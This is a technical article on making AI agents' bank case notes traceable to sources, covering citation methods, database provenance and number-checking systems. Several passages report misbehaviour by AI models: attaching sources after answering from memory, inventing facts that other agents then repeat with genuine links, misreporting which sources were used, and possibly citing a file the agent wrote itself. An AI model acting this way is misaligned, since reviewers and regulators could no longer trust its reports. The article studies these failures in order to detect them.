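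| Select evidence first | Uncited sentences; citations to whole documents | Details from outside the selected passages; omitted evidence | More model calls |
| Fill typed fields | Miscopied names, dates and amounts | A real value in the wrong place | Stiff, repetitive sentences |

### Citing while writing

In the simplest design, the agent receives numbered source records and an instruction to put the number of the supporting record after each factual sentence. For statement C, it would write that Marlow wired $128,000 to Orient Weave Trading on 20 March, then add the number of the wire record. This takes a single pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that the method depends on how precisely the model follows the prompt's format.

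Models don't always add citations when instructed to. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024), a Gemini model given this instruction left 26.9% of its sentences uncited when answering questions. Its citations pointed to whole documents, so the cited text behind each sentence averaged 2,153 tokens (words or parts of words). A current model would probably leave fewer sentences uncited, but a citation to an entire customer file would still be of little use to a reviewer.

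### How Anthropic's API returns exact passages

Anthropic (2025) released a feature that lets its Claude models cite specific passages. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, the API first splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Developers can instead supply custom content, which is made up of blocks of text that the API leaves whole. Claude writes its answer with pointers in a standard format, and the API converts each pointer into the quoted passage and its location. The location is a range of characters in plain text, pages in a PDF, or blocks in custom content.

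Custom blocks suit transaction records because a bank can make each deposit a separate block. If Marlow's 14 deposits are the first blocks in the document, a citation to all of them runs from 0 to 14, because numbering starts at 0 and the end number is exclusive. The last deposit is block 13, and a display that treated the end number as inclusive would highlight a fifteenth row. PDF page numbers start at 1 but also use an exclusive end, so a citation to page 5 alone runs from 5 to 6.

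Claude can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text, so the bank might have to convert an old court record to text before Claude can cite it. Claude also can't cite a document's title or context fields. If the bank puts the account number in one of those fields, Claude can read it but can't cite it.

The feature can also return one citation for each extracted value, such as a wire's date or amount. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, because prompting for JSON output alone may produce few or no citations. Even then, the API doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for every field, so the bank's own code has to check for both.

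In Anthropic's internal tests, the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives. Endex, which makes an agent for financial firms, said its source hallucinations and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%. Neither figure measures how often the quoted passages supported the claims.

### Writing first and finding sources afterwards

An agent can also draft the note without citations, then search for evidence for each claim. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes RARR, a method that searches for evidence for text from any model and edits unsupported statements while keeping as much of the original as it can. A bank could use this design to add citations to paragraphs that an investigator typed.

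Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets. Their correctness score combines precision (the share of the citations given that are right) and recall (the share of the dataset's reference citations that the system found). Their most elaborate methods scored as follows:

| Dataset | While writing: correctness | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: correctness | Afterwards: coverage |
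|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |
| ALCE (answering questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific text) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between citing afterwards, which covers more, and citing while writing, which is more precise. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work and citing while writing for strict checks of single claims. But the table shows a clear trade-off only on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness was nearly equal.

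The coverage figures are also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage as the share of reference citations that appear in the answer. This sounds the same as recall, but the two differ widely in the paper's results. On ALCE, for example, citing afterwards gave 32% recall and 75% coverage.

Searching for documents often affected the results more than when the citations were added. On FEVER, searching raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%, but on ALCE it lowered the score for citing afterwards from 88% to 34%. Nearly all the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current agent would achieve.

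### Sources that support a claim they did not produce

Suppose the model recalls from its training data that a David Chen committed tax fraud, and writes this into Marlow's note. A second pass searches for "David Chen tax fraud" and finds the 2017 court record. Because the second pass searched for evidence that agreed with the claim, the note now cites a genuine source for a conviction that belongs to a different David Chen.

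In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model is given retrieved documents to work from. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that agrees. They consider citations unfaithful by design when a separate search adds them after the answer is written.

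Citing while writing doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a few words, such as "Emperor penguin", from a statement the model had given a citation for, added them to a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

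Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of the model's answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

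The model switched to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, a loose count gave misleading rates of 79% to 90%, because the control showed that the model cited every one of those passages without the planted words too. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better at citing.

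This experiment tests how a model picks its citation, not where it got the answer. The model may well have read the Ledger article and cited the wrong passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the origin of the answer more directly by replacing a fact, such as a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asking the question again. If the model still gave the original date, it was answering from memory.

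In tests of six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from the model's memory. The rate depended on how implausible the false date was. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 13.3% when the date was off by 18 to 40 years and 8.5% when it was off by 2 to 5 years. The four larger models still attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory.

An automatic checker that judged whether the cited passages supported each claim did no better than chance at finding claims made from memory. In one model's 35 cases, however, none of the cited passages contained the date the model gave, so an exact comparison of dates would have caught all 35. The same comparison would miss claims made from memory in an ordinary case file, where the memory and the record agree.

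In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the passage's false date but also gave the real one and added a comment that the source seemed wrong. A case-note format should leave room for such comments, because they help the reviewer see what to check.

Asking the model which sources it used is unreliable. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model without special training reported using a passage in 98% of cases where the passage had influenced its answer, but also in 65% of cases where it had not. Special training cut the 65% to between 21% and 38%. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers have to examine the model's internals, since its text can be identical whether it used the document or its memory. A bank can't do that with most commercial models, but it can copy Abbas and colleagues' method, for example by changing the wire to $118,000 in a test copy of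 Marlow's file and checking whether the note changes too.

Most of the claims in Marlow's note probably didn't come from the model's memory, because a model is unlikely to have learned a small importer's deposits in training. Claims about court cases, sanctions and well-known companies are more likely to come from memory. If the agent finds a source after writing a claim, a reviewer can still use it to confirm the claim, but not to learn why the agent made it. The note should mark such citations as later additions, and the second pass should also look for records that contradict the draft.

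### Selecting the evidence first

Slobodkin and colleagues introduced a design in which the model selects its evidence before writing instead of after. The model first copies relevant passages word for word from the documents, and software discards any passage it can't find there. The model then groups the passages that belong in the same sentence and puts the groups in order. Finally, it writes one sentence per group, using the sentences it has already written as context. Each sentence cites the group of passages it was written from.

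For statement C, the agent would select the wire record and the total from B before writing about the 97%. If it selected only the wire record, the missing total would be obvious at the planning stage.

Human annotators compared this design with citing while writing:

| Task and measure | Cite while writing | Select first |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions: fully supported sentences | 87.6% | 94.4% |
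| Answering questions: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Summarising documents: fully supported sentences | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summarising documents: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

Checking was faster because the selected passages were much shorter than whole documents. Short passages also leave out more, which helps explain the lower support for summaries. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. The writing model had access to the text around its selected passages and sometimes used details from it. In a bank's records, the next row may belong to another customer, so it would be safer to give the writing model only the selected rows.

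The text remained fluent, with annotators rating it 4.9 out of 5 on both tasks. Giving the model the earlier sentences made about 30% of sentences fit together better. The method needs several model calls instead of one.

Selecting evidence first can also make a one-sided note look complete. If the agent does not select an invoice that explains Marlow's wire, every sentence about the wire can be well supported even though the note omits the innocent explanation. The bank should therefore keep a list of records the agent retrieved but did not select.

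### Filling sentences from typed fields

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) has the model write field names where exact values should go, and a parser replaces them with data. C1 might start as "On [wire date], [customer] wired [amount] to [beneficiary]". Because the parser copies $128,000 from the data, the model can't mistype it, and the amount stays linked to its source field. But the model can still write ordinary prose between the fields, including a figure of its own. A bank could have code reject any number that did not come from a field.

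*Provenance Before Prose* (2026), a paper on statistical reports, gives the model less freedom. Code writes all the numerical content from pointers to the evidence, and the model adds only short connecting paragraphs. The paper contrasts this with a hybrid template, in which the model reads the records and chooses a value for each slot. With that template, the model can put the account balance where the wire amount belongs, and the sentence will still read well.

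In the stricter version, code fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength before the model starts writing. The limit on strength would be useful in a case note. A rule could allow "each deposit was under $10,000", which the rows can justify, but forbid "Marlow structured its deposits".

Structured output is already familiar in this field. Torres and colleagues use a cited format for alert triage, and the agent in OpenAI's example fills in a structured finding. But a note written entirely this way would be tedious, and no field contains the judgment in F. It makes sense to combine the designs. Code can write B and C from the ledger, and the agent can select its premises before writing F. A later search can look for evidence for anything an investigator adds by hand.

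### Errors passed from one agent to another

Any of these designs can fail if the agent that writes the note never sees the original records. Hirsch and colleagues studied this problem in three open-source systems that write research reports: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

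Their test compares a sentence only with the information that its agent received. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the input passages that support the sentence and checks their citations. It then assigns at most one of four errors:

| Error | Definition | How it could happen in Marlow's note |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | The drafting agent adds that Marlow used three branches |
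| Uncited input reliance | The sentence needs input that had no citation | It repeats an unsourced remark from a research note |
| Uncited output | The input had a citation but the sentence has none | It reports the wire and drops the record's identifier |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence cites only some of the sources it needs | It cites the wire for the 97% but not the deposits |

The researchers ran this test on 20 research questions, with up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The error rates were:

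| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, word-for-word extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |

MS-Agent's reporter drafts the report, and the orchestrator then edits it. Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's search summaries, which combine several pages, were wrong far more often than the other systems' single-page summaries. The agents also ran on different models, so the differences can't all be due to their roles. For example, AI-Q's orchestrator used GPT-5.2, while its researcher used a much smaller open model.

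Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in the final report to their origin, starting with the orchestrator. If its sentence passed the test, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the supporting passage, and continued until an agent failed or they reached an original page. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. About 30% of the errors at AI-Q's orchestrator were hallucinations and 70% were citation errors.

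That 84.7% may overstate the orchestrator's role. The search for the source of an error stops at the first failing agent it finds, so if the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The judge model is also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

The researchers then tested two changes to AI-Q separately, on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher agents' notes with raw extracts from the pages they cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and 91.0% respectively, and the quality of the reports hardly changed. The standard errors on recall were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the exact size of the recall gain is uncertain.

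The instruction mainly affected sentences with no citation, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator may have added citations that did not fully cover its sentences.

An error can also pass through later agents without any of them making a new mistake. In one AI-Q report, a search summary included an invented US Space Force plan to share tracking data. The researcher agent repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator repeated it again. In another report, a researcher agent invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands. The orchestrator replaced it with a vague sentence about scheduling but kept the link to the official documentation, which made the invention harder to spot.

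The same could happen to Marlow. Suppose a transaction agent writes "cash deposits at several branches" and cites 14 rows that all show the same branch. If a drafting agent repeats the claim and keeps every identifier, a check against the transaction agent's summary would miss the error, but a check against the rows would catch it. The drafting agent should therefore receive the rows along with any summary, and the final check should use the original records. The bank also needs to save each agent's inputs and outputs so it can tell which agent introduced the error.

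### Co-Investigator AI's drafting and validation agents

Co-Investigator AI, Naik and colleagues' chain of specialist agents, relies on many such hand-offs. Its drafting agent reasons step by step through the findings it receives, and the agents attach confidence scores that reflect the strength of the evidence. A privacy layer masks sensitive details before they reach an outside model and restores them in the draft.

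The validation agent checks each draft against the rules and compares the draft's risks and patterns with the specialist agents' findings. It also checks amounts, date ranges, jurisdictions and customer identities against the original parsed data. Any problems go to an investigator. The comparison with the specialist agents' findings can catch a drafting error, but not a mistake already present in those findings. The check against the parsed data could catch that mistake if it covered the detail in question.

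Naik and colleagues used an automated test to compare the drafts with narratives written by investigators, scoring the facts in the introduction and the similarity of the main text across seven categories. Six investigators from a financial technology company also rated the system from 1 to 5. It scored 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, which the paper converts to 70% and 61%.

The second figure is an opinion score divided by five, although the paper later describes it as a time saving of around 61%. Calculated this way, even the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. The "perfect accuracy" the paper reports for detecting unusual locations is also a rating, an average of 5 out of 5.

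The evaluation doesn't report what share of claims the records supported or how many invented details the drafts contained. A draft that attributed the other David Chen's conviction to Marlow's manager could have scored well, because it would have looked complete and read much like an investigator's own narrative.

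## Tracing totals, counts and percentages to queries and rows

The $131,600 in statement B doesn't appear in any single row, so its citation has to link to the query and the sum as well as the deposits. If the note cites only the deposits, a reviewer can repeat the addition but can't tell what rule selected them or what it left out.

Selection errors are easy to make. Suppose a teller posts another customer's $9,400 in cash to Marlow's account on 10 March, and the bank reverses the deposit the next day. Ledgers commonly record a reversal as a new entry and leave the original in place. An agent that adds up all cash credits from 3 to 19 March will then include money that was never Marlow's:

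| | All cash credits | Cash credits less reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 15 | 14 |
| Total | $141,000 | $131,600 |
| Wire to Dubai as a share of the total | 90.8% | 97.3% |

All 15 rows are genuine and the addition is correct, so citing every row would not reveal the error.

### Why-, where- and how-provenance

Database researchers use the word provenance for the link between a query's result and the data behind it. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, compare three kinds. To see how they differ, take three rows from two tables:

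| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| c | Customers | Marlow Fabrics LLC, account 4417 |
| d1 | Deposits | Account 4417, Elm Street branch, $9,500 |
| d2 | Deposits | Account 4417, Elm Street branch, $9,200 |

A query asks at which branches Marlow deposited cash. The database matches the account numbers in the two tables and returns "Elm Street".

| Kind | What it records | For "Elm Street" |
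|---|---|---|
| Why-provenance | Sets of rows that are enough to produce the result | {c, d1} and {c, d2} |
| Where-provenance | The cells from which the query copied the value | The branch cells in d1 and d2 |
| How-provenance | The way the query combined the rows | c × d1 + c × d2 |

In the last formula, multiplication means the query used the rows together, and addition means either combination is enough to produce the result. Row c is missing from the where-provenance because the query used it to find the account but copied nothing from it.

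Where-provenance works for a copied fact, such as the wire amount. It can't explain B's total, because no cell contains $131,600 for a query to copy.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) introduced how-provenance in *Provenance Semirings* because a list of contributing rows can hide important differences. In one of their examples, two results depend on the same two rows, r and s, so a citation to "rows r and s" would look the same for both. The formula for the first result is 2r² + rs, where r² means that the query matched row r with itself, and the formula for the second is 2s² + rs. If row r turns out to be false, a reviewer can replace r with 0. The first formula then becomes 0, so that result loses all its support, while the second becomes 2s² and its result stands.

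Provenance also depends on the wording of the query. Cheney and colleagues give pairs of queries that always return the same results but have different provenance. The bank should therefore save the query that ran, since a tidier version that the agent writes afterwards may use the rows differently.

### Extending provenance to sums

These formulas explain why a result appears in the output. They aren't enough for a sum, because removing a row can change the sum while leaving it in the output. Storing a total for every possible combination of missing rows would require 32,768 totals for 15 deposits.

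Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, instead attach a label to each value inside the total. Their example is a department with three salaries of 20, 10 and 15, whose total they write as:

p₁ ⊗ 20 + p₂ ⊗ 10 + p₃ ⊗ 15

The symbol ⊗ ties each salary to the label of its row. When every label is 1, the total is 45. Setting p₃ to 0 deletes the third row and lowers the total to 30. Each row adds only one term to the expression.

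The expression for the faulty Marlow query has 15 terms. Setting the reversed deposit's label to 0 lowers the total from $141,000 to $131,600 without running another query.

A label can also be a count, which exposes double counting. Suppose the agent joins the deposits to a table of people who may sign for the account, and Marlow has two signers. Each deposit now appears twice, and the total doubles to $263,200. A list of distinct rows would still have the right 14 entries, but the expression would show a count of 2 for every deposit.

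Conditions on totals, as in a query for the days when Marlow's cash deposits exceeded $10,000, are harder to trace. Amsterdamer and colleagues represented such a comparison as a symbol, to evaluate once the labels had values. In *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) defined provenance for these queries and added it to ProvSQL, software that tracks provenance in an ordinary database. Their general method tests the condition on every combination of rows that might be present. They also give faster methods for counts, sums, minimums and maximums.

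If Marlow deposited $9,300 and $9,500 on the same day, that day's total exceeds $10,000 only if both deposits stand. The provenance would show that reversing either deposit removes the day from the result.

A bank doesn't need ProvSQL for statement B, because for a simple sum, a formula and a list of the deposits' identifiers and amounts record the same information. ProvSQL would be more useful when a query joins several tables or selects days or customers by their totals.

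### What to record with each figure

Scientists have a similar problem when they cite part of a database that keeps changing. The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, recommends citing the query. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) explains that the database should keep old versions of its data and record when each change took effect. The database should also store the query with the time it ran, give it a permanent identifier, and calculate a checksum (a hash) of the result. Anyone can then rerun the query on the data as it stood and compare the checksums.

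For the total in B, a bank could keep this record:

| Item | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Query text | The exact query that selected the deposits | The rule the query applied |
| Parameters | Account 4417; 3 to 19 March 2026 | The account and period |
| Data version | Ledger as of 24 March 2026, 10:30 | Whether later changes explain a different result |
| Filters | Cash credits only; reversed deposits excluded | What the query left out |
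| Row identifiers | The 14 deposits | Each date and amount |
| Formula | Sum of the 14 amounts | The arithmetic |
| Result | $131,600 | The figure in the note |
| Rounding | None | Whether the note changed the result |
| Hash | Fingerprint of the sorted rows | Whether the saved rows have changed |

The query text already includes the filters, but a reviewer who can't read database code needs them in plain words. Listing the rows each filter removed would also help. Here that list would contain the $9,400 deposit, so a reviewer could see at once why the note doesn't count it.

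The rows need a fixed order because the same deposits in a different order would produce a different hash. Rauber and Parsons also recommend a new identifier when the data behind a repeated query has changed, or when two queries differ in meaning, even if they return the same rows. For example, "all cash credits" and "cash credits less reversals" return identical rows for a customer with no reversals, so a bank that tested the faulty query only on such customers would never find the fault.

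According to the recommendations, averages and similar calculations should stay out of the stored query because database systems can differ in numerical precision. In a case note, this separation also helps the reviewer see what went into a total, for example if the query only selects deposits and a separate formula adds them.

Small differences in precision can matter near a threshold. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes an experimental system, built and tested with simulated data, that screens instant euro payments for money laundering. Converting one of its models to a format with less precise arithmetic changed the average risk score by less than one ten-millionth, but 774 of 303,129 decisions changed and the number of alerts rose by 12%. Code should therefore compare amounts with thresholds before rounding. A deposit of $9,999.70 is under $10,000, but a note that rounds to whole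 dollars would show it as $10,000.

Rauber and Parsons say that saved copies can be kept as an extra precaution but must not replace versioned data and stored queries. Banks may have to depart from this recommendation because an investigator may be working from a ledger copy that keeps no old versions. A legal duty to delete data can also make a result impossible to reproduce, and the checksum would reveal the loss but couldn't restore the rows. For a SAR, the bank should save the rows as well as the query.

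The percentage in C needs its own record, which points to the wire and to the record for B. Its formula is $128,000 ÷ $131,600 = 97.26%, rounded to 97% in the note. If B's total changes, software can follow the link and recalculate C.

*VeriGraph* (2026) builds a graph that links the source tables, through each calculation, to the claims in the report. In one example, a report on 138,236 payments, a reader can trace each sentence to the calculation that produced its number. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits AI financial analysts, labels each number as reported or computed and keeps a formula for the computed ones.

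### Who does the calculation

An agent can work out a total in its own text, write a query for the database to run, or choose from a set of approved calculations.

| Method | What the reviewer can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model calculates | Only the answer, by repeating the work | Nothing records which rows it used |
| The model writes a query | The query, the rows and the result | A plausible query measures the wrong thing |
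| The model chooses an approved calculation | The choice and the parameters | It chooses badly, or no approved calculation fits |

Letting the model calculate is a problem even if it adds perfectly, because it may skip a deposit in a long list and its text leaves no calculation to rerun.

A query leaves a better record, but reading it may not reveal its mistakes. Abolfadl gives an example from KONTOGRAPH's code, in which a query counted each account's earlier payments using a left join. A left join keeps an account in the result even if it has no matching payments, by giving it a row with blank payment fields. The query counted all rows, including this one, so every account seemed to have one earlier payment when it made its first.

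This error passed code review. In Marlow's note, it could make a first wire to Orient Weave appear to be the second, so the payment would look more routine than it was. Another error in the same code mixed up an account's incoming and outgoing payments, so a query for the number of payments sent could return the number received.

Automated tests found both errors. One group of tests calculated each value with two separate implementations and compared the results. Another changed all the payments after a given time and checked that earlier values stayed the same. Tests like these can catch mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for.

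Approved calculations let a bank do this testing before an investigation begins. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system for clinical trial reports in which fixed code performs every logical and mathematical check, and the language model only interprets text and searches documents.

A bank could define a calculation called "cash deposited, less reversals" that takes only the account and the dates as inputs. The agent could still enter the wrong dates, so the definition has to state whether the period includes its last day. KONTOGRAPH's time windows, for example, include the start but exclude the end. Under that rule, a query for B has to end at the start of 20 March, or it will miss the deposits of 19 March.

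A fault in a shared calculation affects every case note that uses it. Shared calculations also don't cover questions that nobody anticipated, such as how often Marlow's deposits followed a visit by the same courier. A sensible compromise is to require approved calculations for common figures and let the agent write queries for the rest. The note should mark the figures that come from the agent's own queries so that the reviewer knows which queries to read closely.

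### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A model can miscopy a figure even when the calculation behind it is right. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank paper (Solatorio, 2025), makes the software that displays the text responsible for catching these errors.

The data source returns each value with an identifier, a unit, a period and the person, place or thing it describes. The model has to put every number it writes inside a tag with the matching identifier. Before the text appears on screen, the display software looks up each identifier and compares the number in the text with the stored value. It marks matching numbers as verified, adds a warning to those that fail the check, and leaves untagged numbers unmarked. The model can't fake the mark by writing a tick in its answer, because the software ignores such symbols.

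The bank has to decide what counts as a match:

| Rule | Stored value | Text that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $131,600 | $131,600 |
| Rounded to a whole percent | 97.26% | 97% |
| Equivalent unit | $131,600 | $131.6 thousand |
| Within 2%, with a word such as "about" | $131,600 | about $130,000 |

In Solatorio's demonstration, the stored figure for economic growth in the Philippines was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the rule requiring an exact match produced a warning. A rule that strict would flag almost every percentage in a case note, and reviewers might stop paying attention to the warnings. A rule that rounded to whole numbers would be too loose, because it would let 6% pass for 5.7%.

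Solatorio proves that software following these rules can't mark a number as verified unless it matches a stored value. Solatorio doesn't measure how often models add the tags. If a model leaves out many tags, correct figures will appear unverified.

The scheme also covers only single stored values and leaves totals and ratios to future work. A bank could work around this by storing the result of each approved calculation with its own identifier. The display would then show that the note's $131,600 matches the calculated total.

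*Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes an agent system for trading, extends such checks to computed figures. The system accepts a figure only if the stated expression produces it and evidence exists for every number in the expression. If a claim concerns one run of a calculation, a matching figure from another run doesn't count. The system also excludes from the evidence any file that the model wrote or edited, because an agent could otherwise save its own total to a file and cite it. These checks don't cover every unit label or financial interpretation.

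None of these checks would catch the faulty Marlow query, because the database did return $141,000, the note copies that figure correctly, and $128,000 ÷ $141,000 does equal 90.8%.

### Why rerunning a query confirms its mistakes

If a reviewer reruns "all cash credits" on the saved data, the result is again 15 deposits totaling $141,000, and the hash matches. A second agent given the same query will get the same result. The rerun shows that nobody invented or altered the total, but it doesn't test whether the query should have counted the reversed deposit.

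The mistake may not change the decision to file, but it would put a false detail in the SAR. A narrative that lists each deposit would include a $9,400 deposit that Marlow never made. The lower percentage would also make the wire appear to match the cash less closely than it did.

A laboratory example shows how an independent calculation differs from a rerun. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook in which people and AI agents store measurements with links to the raw files. All 46 stored numbers passed the notebook's automatic check for changes. The researchers then recalculated the numbers from the raw files without using the notebook's file-reading functions. The results matched 44 of the stored numbers to high precision, but the other two only to within an order of magnitude. A number can therefore pass the automatic check even when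 another reasonable method would give a very different answer.

For B, the bank needs a definition of "cash deposited" that doesn't come from the agent's query, such as "cash credits posted to the account during the period, excluding any that the bank had reversed by the date of the data." Someone who understands the ledger should write this definition before the investigation, and separate code should apply it. The code returns 14 deposits and $131,600, and comparing these figures with the agent's reveals the reversed deposit.

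The second calculation won't catch a mistake that its own definition repeats. If the person who wrote it also forgot about reversals, both totals would be $141,000. Comparing the total with the change in the account balance could catch the error. If the account had no other activity, 15 deposits and the wire would raise the balance by $13,000. The actual increase is $3,600, which leaves $9,400 to explain.

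The bank can also borrow KONTOGRAPH's idea of making a change that should not affect the result. In a test copy of the ledger, staff can add a deposit and its reversal, then rerun the calculation. If the total changes, the calculation is wrong. This test works even if nobody knows the correct total.

The final note should include the part of the definition that affected the result, as in "14 cash deposits totalling $131,600, excluding one $9,400 deposit that the bank reversed." An examiner who finds 15 credits in the ledger will then know why the count is 14.

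### When a language model processes the data itself

Sometimes there is no query to inspect because the model selected and counted the items itself. For example, an agent might read 40 pages of emails and report how many times Marlow's manager asked about cash limits.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a method for tracing an LLM's answers back to the input. BLIP looks for a small part of the input that leads the same model to the same answer. The paper calls this part verifiable provenance. It is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

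BLIP first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model reproduces its answer. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to repeatedly halving the range of possible cut-off points. It then removes sentences from the remaining blocks, keeping each removal only if the answer stays the same. If the blocks contain many sentences, it removes them in groups of one, two, four and so on to reduce the number of calls to the model.

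On five sets of questions about documents, BLIP's final passages contained about 3% to 11% of the text. Finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. The passages always reproduced the answer, because BLIP keeps only passages that do.

Asking a model to list its own evidence was much less reliable. The sentences GPT-4o listed reproduced its answer in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These models are now old, so current ones may do better.

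Lin and colleagues also tested BLIP on tables for which they knew the correct source rows. It found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions, compared with 58% to 83% for the language models when asked directly. In a separate study, eight participants rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary relevance search.

BLIP works for many lookups, and for counts and sums of positive amounts, because leaving out a relevant row normally changes the answer. It can fail badly on averages. Lin and colleagues point out that the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone gives the same answer.

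In Marlow's case, this would produce an especially misleading citation. The average deposit is $9,400 with or without the reversed deposit, which was also $9,400, so BLIP could cite the reversed deposit as the only evidence for the average.

The claim that each deposit was under $10,000 has a similar problem. A model asked "Was every deposit under $10,000?" may answer yes based on a single deposit, but a reviewer needs all 14 to check the claim.

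BLIP can't detect a wrong answer either. It runs the same model on the same question with less text, so it can reproduce a mistake as easily as a correct answer. The passage it finds may also match the answer by coincidence. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a scientific paper was published, and one of the passages is a reference to a different paper from the same year. BLIP can search for several passages and let the user choose, but the user still has to read them.

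Lin and colleagues recommend a database query and conventional provenance for questions with exact conditions on structured data. Nearly everything in statements B and C fits that description. BLIP is more useful for the emails, where a reviewer could read a few sentences instead of 40 pages.

### A report that cited zero payments

Ordinary code can also produce a sentence that has no supporting evidence. KONTOGRAPH drafts parts of suspicious activity reports from explanations of its alerts. Some explanations list specific payments, such as two transfers without which the risk score would have stayed below the threshold. Others give only an overall indicator, such as the volume of recent payments, and identify no transaction.

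The system used the same template for both kinds. When an explanation had no payments to list, the template produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s):". The count was accurate, so a check against its source would have passed. But the sentence, intended for a regulator, still implied that the alert was based on transactions.

Abolfadl fixed this by giving each kind of explanation its own wording. For an overall indicator, the text now states that the explanation doesn't identify any transaction and isn't enough by itself to identify reportable conduct.

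A case-note system should not fill a template if the list of cited records is empty. If zero is the correct finding, for example because Marlow had never paid Orient Weave before March, the system should state that in a separate sentence and cite the search log, as it would for any other absence.

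## Correctly copied numbers that describe the wrong thing

The faulty query in Marlow's case counted a deposit that the bank had reversed. An agent can also make a mistake without calculating anything, by copying a number correctly but describing it as something else. *NumTrace*, a test of AI financial analysts from researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, calls this a "right number, wrong account" error and measures how often it happens in answers drawn from company filings.

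One question was how many shares of the games publisher Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. It had copied the number exactly from a Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings. But those 256 shares belonged to one member firm, and the group's three filers together held 2,854,645.

A check that only looks for the number in the cited filing would accept 256. A comparison with the right answer would reject it, but wouldn't show whether the agent had invented the number, miscopied it or misunderstood it.

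### How the test works

The 540 questions cover three kinds of document that companies and investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC):

- 120 questions ask about the financial statements of 30 large companies, such as how much debt falls due within a year.
- 200 ask about pay that the same companies owe their executives at a later date. The agent has to find the right plan, executive and year.
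- 220 ask about holdings on Form 13F, including 60 about the combined holding of a group like Point72.

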